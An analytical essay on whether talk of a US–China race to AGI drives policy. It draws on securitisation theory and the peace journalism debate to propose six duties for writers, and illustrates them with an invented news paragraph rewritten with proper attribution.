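American policy on chips has been inconsistent, which suggests that race language does not strongly control what governments do. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, September 2025) reported that the Trump administration was moving ahead with plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Dario Amodei said at an Axios event that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, agreed that America should keep its most advanced chips under control, but she also saw a chance to spread American technology around the world.

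That December the administration announced that it would approve exports of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips to China, a decision the Council on Foreign Relations discussed in a media briefing. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its main rival chips that could help build it. In November 2026 the administration tightened access again. Officials had talked about a race throughout, so race language alone can't explain why policy loosened and then tightened.

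The chip sales are evidence against the claim that talk of a race to AGI has taken over American policy. They don't show that race language in general has no effect, because David Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, and a government with that goal can pursue it by selling chips to almost anyone. The sales also illustrate how little "America must win" commits a politician to, since Amodei and Su could both say it.

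The talks between Washington and Beijing also count against the idea that rhetoric decides policy. In the spring of 2026, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. By the autumn he was negotiating with China about AI safety himself, so he evidently saw no conflict between talking about leadership and negotiating.

He might have found it easier to negotiate if he and his colleagues had talked less about dominance. The governments could perhaps have set up their incident channel in 2024, when the Geneva talks stalled, or agreed to more than a channel. But those talks may have stalled for other reasons, such as the chip controls. These cases also mix reporters' descriptions of a race with officials' promises to win it, so even a clear link between rhetoric and the slow progress would not show whether the descriptions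 or the promises were to blame.

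## Whether one can write about the race without feeding it

Even people who deny that there is an AI race have to mention it. Arbel and Tokson called their paper *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Liu and Widder called theirs *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, and the Cambridge anthology critical of the phrase "AI arms race" has it in the title. Someone who sees only the titles learns that people argue about something called the AI arms race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also had to describe the rush when they asked researchers for better ways to describe it.

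Scholars of international security have argued about this problem since the 1990s, mostly in connection with immigration and terrorism.

### Turning an issue into a threat

According to the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, an official who calls something a security problem is both describing it and doing something by saying so, as people do when they bet or promise. He is claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block the threat. Wæver called this securitisation.

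An official who says that American companies will lose some exports to Chinese AI is talking about trade. If he says that China will control America's future unless America builds AGI first, and that safety rules must not get in the way, he is trying to securitise AI. People who securitise an issue typically argue that if the country fails to deal with the threat, nothing else will matter, because the country won't survive or won't be free.

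*Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) explains that calling something a security threat is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts it. Full securitisation also requires emergency action and a break from rules that would normally bind the speaker. By that standard, Americans have only partly securitised the AI race. Officials restricted chip exports on security grounds but later loosened the restrictions, and the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws.

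Wæver generally considered securitisation a failure of normal politics. He preferred "desecuritisation", moving an issue back into ordinary public debate. For AI, that would mean arguing about export licences, electricity prices and safety tests one at a time, as Congress argues about farm subsidies.

The threat the speaker names also matters. Someone who warns that uncontrolled AI will kill Americans and Chinese alike is securitising AI too, but the exceptional measure may be a joint halt of the kind MIRI wants, which would end the race. Still, an official who hears that AI could kill everyone may decide that America had better be the one to control it.

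### Huysmans's dilemma

If calling immigration a security problem helps to make it one, scholars who write about "immigration and security" may be helping too. Huysmans (1998), in *Dire et écrire la sécurité* ("Saying and Writing Security"), gives the example of research into whether Turkish immigration is correlated with the heroin trade. Even if the researcher finds no correlation, by looking for one she has suggested that it was a sensible question to ask about Turks.

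Jef Huysmans concluded that writing about security is never innocent. Yet a scholar who opposes treating immigrants as a threat can't just avoid the subject, because she would then have nothing to say about what the police and ministers are doing. He called this the normative dilemma. Wæver and his colleagues had already faced some of it when they asked whether their own concept of "societal security" might make xenophobia respectable. They decided to take the risk because they needed the concept to understand what was happening.

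Garrison Lovely's search for evidence behind Helberg's remark resembles the heroin research. He found nothing in the commission's report to show that China was racing, but some readers may have concluded that American policy should depend on whether it was. If evidence of a Chinese project turned up later, those readers might think it settled the case for an American one. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be a mistake even then. A sceptic can avoid giving that impression by saying both that the evidence is weak and that better evidence wouldn't settle what America should do.

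Psychologists used to worry that repeating a falsehood to correct it would make people believe it more. But in 2017 Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim than when they left it out. So Arbel and Tokson are unlikely to convince people that there is a race by denying it. But Huysmans was worried about which questions people think are worth asking, which this research didn't test.

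He also describes a common attempt to escape the dilemma. Critics first say criminologists' talk turns immigrants into criminals in the public mind, which treats language as a force that shapes society. Then they say the talk misrepresents immigrants, which treats language as a description of facts that exist independently of it. Critics of the AI race make the same switch when they call the race both a fiction and a self-fulfilling prophecy.

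The switch seems harmless in their case. The rumour ruined Merton's bank even though the bank was sound. Whether immigration is "a security problem" depends largely on how people decide to treat it. But China's leaders either have or haven't ordered a crash programme to build AGI, even if few people know which. Writers on AI can try to find out and report what they learn.

### Analysts, advisers and critics

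Taureck rejects most of this criticism of Wæver. In her view, politicians securitise things and the theorist only traces how they do it. She thinks the critics are blaming the theory for not saying what security should do, when it is meant only to explain what security does. Taureck accepts that an analyst's writing is unavoidably political in Huysmans's sense, but she doubts that this matters much, because such writing "can never replace the political act", a phrase she takes from Wæver.

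Taureck's defence works well for historians of the race story. When Yi-Ling Liu lists what technology companies told the White House about China, she isn't lobbying the White House herself. The defence also works, up to a point, for reporters, who can't suspend a law or declare an emergency. But it only shows that reporters and politicians do different things. On the co-author view, reporters are at fault for helping politicians succeed. Taureck herself also says that a securitising move needs an audience to accept it, and reporters influence what audiences accept.

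Remaining a pure observer is also hard. In "Observers or Advocates?" (1999), the political scientist Johan Eriksson argued that Wæver and his colleagues had themselves widened the list of possible threats by writing about economic and environmental security. Wæver himself says, in a passage Taureck quotes, that analysts should try to "manage and avoid spirals" of insecurity, even if they occasionally have to use securitisation, which he calls a dubious instrument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arguably used securitisation this way when they told governments to fear sabotage of their AI projects, hoping this fear would restrain them.

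Other scholars want experts to take a more active part, and *A Critical Application of Securitization Theory* (Charrett, 2009) reviews several of their proposals. Michael Williams and Richard Wyn Jones argue that anyone who declares a threat can be challenged on whether the claim is true, whether the response is right and whether the speaker is sincere. Readers of Helberg's remark could usefully ask what evidence he had, whether a crash programme would help and whether his connection with Palantir mattered. Charrett objects that powerful people often decide who gets to ask. Migrants, for example, are seldom invited to discuss whether they are a threat.

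Rita Floyd thinks securitisation is sometimes good and sometimes bad, so she wants analysts to weigh the consequences in each case and advise officials accordingly. Her approach has an advantage when applied to AI, because it allows that the danger may be real. But it requires analysts to predict how Washington and Beijing will react to what they publish, which nobody can do reliably. It would suit a newspaper reporter less well than a private adviser who knows the officials.

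Charrett would rather have analysts examine where a speaker's authority comes from and include people the debate leaves out. A writer on AI could disclose an executive's defence contracts and interview Chinese safety researchers, or officials in Kenya and Brazil, whose countries would be affected by the outcome. This is good advice, though a Chinese researcher may not be free to say what she thinks. Charrett's claim that her approach can overcome the dilemma is too optimistic. Someone could read an article that quotes many Kenyan officials and still conclude that there is an AI race and that Kenya is worried about it.

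### What peace journalism gets right

War reporters have had a similar argument. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung complained that most coverage of conflict was "war journalism", in which reporters show two sides fighting over one goal, rely on official sources and assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. He wanted "peace journalism", in which reporters would look for other parties, deeper causes, less visible harm and efforts to reach a settlement.

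Jake Lynch and Annabel McGoldrick, two British journalists, turned this into practical advice in their 2005 book *Peace Journalism*. In Frontline Club's *Excerpts from Peace Journalism*, they tell reporters that a conflict always has more than two parties, that each party has interests, some of them hidden, and that non-violent responses are always possible. They also advise separating the factions within each party. A reporter who took this advice would write less about "China" and more about DeepSeek, the ministries, and a provincial government that wants a data centre. Instead of "America", the reporter would write about Nvidia, Anthropic and the Commerce Department, which disagree about selling chips.

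The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The MAIEI Learning Community Report* (2021) suggested using peace journalism to cover AI. It criticised a headline about China and the US being "locked in a superpower tech war" for ignoring the complexity of both countries' governments and companies. It also wanted reporters to interview people harmed by AI and to write more about how to repair the damage. The report also told writers to explain that AI is "very narrow" and that AGI isn't close. That advice is now outdated, so rules for reporters should probably leave out judgements about the technology.

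David Loyn, a BBC correspondent and the best-known critic of peace journalism, objects in *Good journalism or peace journalism?* that Lynch and McGoldrick are trying to impose a new orthodoxy and that they condemn all other reporting as war journalism. He argues that "the opposite of Peace Journalism is good journalism". In Frontline Club's *War and Peace*, he writes that reporters' only agenda should be to explain what is happening: "Conflict resolution is something we report on, not something we engage in."

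Global Issues' *The Peace Journalism Option* describes peace journalism as consciously adopting an agenda for peace, which its supporters consider the only genuine alternative to an agenda for war. But a reporter can write without promoting either, for example by saying that a Chinese province has built a data centre and that nobody outside the province knows what it is for.

Thomas Hanitzsch, a German journalism scholar, argued in *The peace journalism controversy*, a 2007 special issue of a journal, that peace journalists exaggerated both the media's power over audiences and the freedom of individual reporters, who have deadlines, editors and owners to satisfy. He also doubted that making peace was a journalist's job.

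Lynch (2007) replied in *Peace Journalism and its discontents* that Loyn oversimplified how news relates to facts, and that Hanitzsch went too far in the other direction by treating news as a matter of convention. McGoldrick (2006) had already argued in *War Journalism and ‘Objectivity’* that the industry's habits can make it harder for broadcasters to meet their public service obligations. A broadcaster required to be impartial, for example, shouldn't take its whole picture of a conflict from one government. Kempf (2007), in *Peace journalism*, calls peace journalism a prerequisite of good journalism.

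To tell good advice from advocacy, one can ask whether the advice would still make sense if China's government really were racing to build AGI. In that case, reporters should still distinguish ministries from companies and cover any talks, but they shouldn't assume that a peaceful solution is available. They should find out whether China would accept inspections, because a reporter who assumes that it would may write hopefully about every meeting and miss that the talks have failed. Loyn is right about the agenda, but Lynch and McGoldrick are right that showing two sides and quoting mainly officials is a choice.

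### Six duties

The arguments about accuracy, rivalry and race language suggest six duties, which a writer can accept whatever she thinks America should do.

1. Say who is racing and for what. Otherwise readers may take a company's sales figures as evidence that a government wants AGI.
2. Attribute claims, and say how the source knows and what he stands to gain. Five articles based on one official's remark can otherwise look like five pieces of evidence.
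3. Report the evidence against a claim as well as the evidence for it. An official who overestimates the chance that a rival is racing may decide to race when he would otherwise have held back.
4. State the costs of racing whenever you state the costs of losing. An official who has heard only about losing has no reason to slow down.
5. Separate forecasts from advice. A reader may agree that China will catch up by 2029 and still think that Congress should keep its safety rules.
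6. Correct errors promptly and where readers will see them. A false report of a race can come true because people believed it, so a writer can't wait for events to expose the mistake.

The fourth duty applies equally to opponents of the race, so it doesn't require everybody to write against racing. Opponents should tell readers what might happen if America slowed down and China didn't.

Here is an invented news paragraph that neglects the first five duties.

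> "China is pulling ahead in the race to AGI, officials warned on Tuesday, after Beijing unveiled a $12 billion computing centre. The project will give China AGI by 2029 unless Washington acts now. The Senate votes next week on a bill to speed up the building of American data centres."

An editor who asked the reporter to make a few phone calls might end up with this:

> Senator Ruth Calloway said on Tuesday that China was "pulling ahead in the race to AGI". Calloway, who is sponsoring a bill to speed up the building of American data centres, cited a $12 billion computing centre that a Chinese province announced this month. The province says the centre is for hospitals and factories, and its plan doesn't mention AGI, though two companies that hope to build AGI may rent space there. Mei Tan, an economist who studies Chinese technology policy, knows of no national AGI project but can't rule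 out a secret one. She puts the chance that a Chinese company will build AGI by 2029 at one in ten. The Senate votes next week on Calloway's bill, which would let American companies skip a safety inspection. Engineers who carry out the inspections say they found serious faults at two sites last year. Calloway says America can't accept the delay that inspections cause.
>
> Correction: An earlier version of this article said that China's central government had announced the centre. The province announced it.

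The original wrote "officials" for one senator with a bill to pass and "Beijing" for a province. It also presented a guess about 2029 as fact and made a demand on Washington in the newspaper's own voice. The new version attributes the forecast to Tan and the advice to Calloway, so readers can accept one and reject the other.

Huysmans might not be satisfied, because the new version still contains the phrase "race to AGI" and encourages readers to ask whether China is winning. But the senator used the phrase, and her reasons for supporting a bill are news. A hawk could also use the new version, since a one-in-ten chance alarms anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be permanent. The reporter shouldn't leave out Tan's estimate to prevent that.

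The new paragraph is about three times as long as the old one, and a news agency reporter may have only twenty minutes to write it. If she has room for only one more sentence, she should give the province's stated purpose for the centre, because Calloway's claim depends on it.

### What caution can cost

Writers who worry about feeding a race may keep important things to themselves. In April 1961 The New York Times had a report that Cuban exiles, with American help, were about to invade Cuba. Before publishing it, editors removed the statement that an invasion was imminent and gave the story a smaller headline. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, was a disaster, and President Kennedy reportedly told one of the editors that he wished the paper had printed more.

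A reporter who found good evidence of a secret Chinese AGI project should usually publish it and explain how sure she is, even if she fears provoking an American one. American voters would have to live with their government's response, and the government would probably learn of the Chinese project anyway. If somebody else leaked the story first, it might lack her caveats.

Geoffrey Dawson, who edited The Times of London and supported the appeasement of Nazi Germany, is an uncomfortable example for peace journalists. He wrote of the Germans in 1937 that he did his utmost to "keep out of the paper anything that might hurt their susceptibilities". Peace journalists can fairly answer that Global Issues advises reporters to document deceit by every party. But an editor with an agenda for peace has a reason to neglect that advice, especially when the deceit makes peace look unlikely.

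Euphemism is a smaller problem. Replacing "race" with "strategic competition" makes a sentence vaguer, but it still describes rivals in a contest. If two governments do begin crash programmes to build AGI first, "race" will be the right word, and people who avoid it will make the danger harder to understand.

None of the six duties requires a writer to hide an important fact or avoid a word. They mostly require her to add things, and a reader may miss a serious warning among the qualifications. So a writer who thinks China is probably racing should say so in the first sentence and then explain her doubts.

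### Readers, expertise and office

A writer's influence also affects how careful she needs to be. Jarrod Hayes, a political scientist, wrote about this on the blog Duck of Minerva after a visit from Matthew Kroenig, a scholar known for his arguments about using force against Iran. When Hayes asked him about Huysmans's dilemma, Kroenig said, roughly, that he wanted to correct misinformation about American policy. Hayes still found himself analysing Kroenig as someone helping to make Iran a threat.

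A blog reader commented that Huysmans overestimates the influence of academics, since even leading ones such as Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer spend much of their time lamenting the failure of American foreign policy. Hayes agreed that the dilemma was negligible for most academics, including himself, but thought it grew with an academic's influence. He compared it to relativity, whose effects are always present but matter only at high speeds.

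This comparison seems right about how much effort a writer should make. An extra day of checking is about as much work for a columnist as for a blogger with 300 readers, but the columnist's mistakes could do far more harm if the vice president reads her column. This doesn't give the blogger permission to be dishonest. The number of readers is also a poor measure of influence, because a memo that three White House officials read may matter more than a magazine cover story.

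Writers often can't tell who will read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues couldn't have counted on Vance reading their work. But a writer who learns that an official has drawn the wrong lesson from her work has a reason to address that lesson in her next piece. Editors have a similar responsibility for headlines, since reporters seldom write them and many people read only the headline. A headline like "China pulls ahead in AGI race" would undo much of the work that went into the new paragraph about Senator Calloway.

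Expertise raises the duty because readers who can't check a claim have to rely on the person making it. Another commenter on Hayes's post thought the real problem was the certainty with which scholars present findings to policymakers. Experts should also say where their expertise ends. An engineer who correctly predicts what the next AI model will do has no special knowledge of what China's leaders want, though impressed readers may trust him on both. A specialist on Chinese politics may be right about the leaders but wrong about how soon AGI will arrive.

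Public office increases the duty most, because officials who talk of a race are partly announcing policy. Vuori defends Wæver's view that speaking of security is itself an act, and wants the speakers to remain responsible for it. Officials also have secret information, which makes them hard to contradict. If a defence secretary hints at classified evidence of a Chinese AGI project, he should release enough of it for outsiders to judge his claim, or say plainly that they can't check it.

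An official can also do more than a reporter to calm a rival. A reporter can write that America may not intend to race for AGI, but an official with the authority to do so can say what America will not build and offer to let inspectors check.
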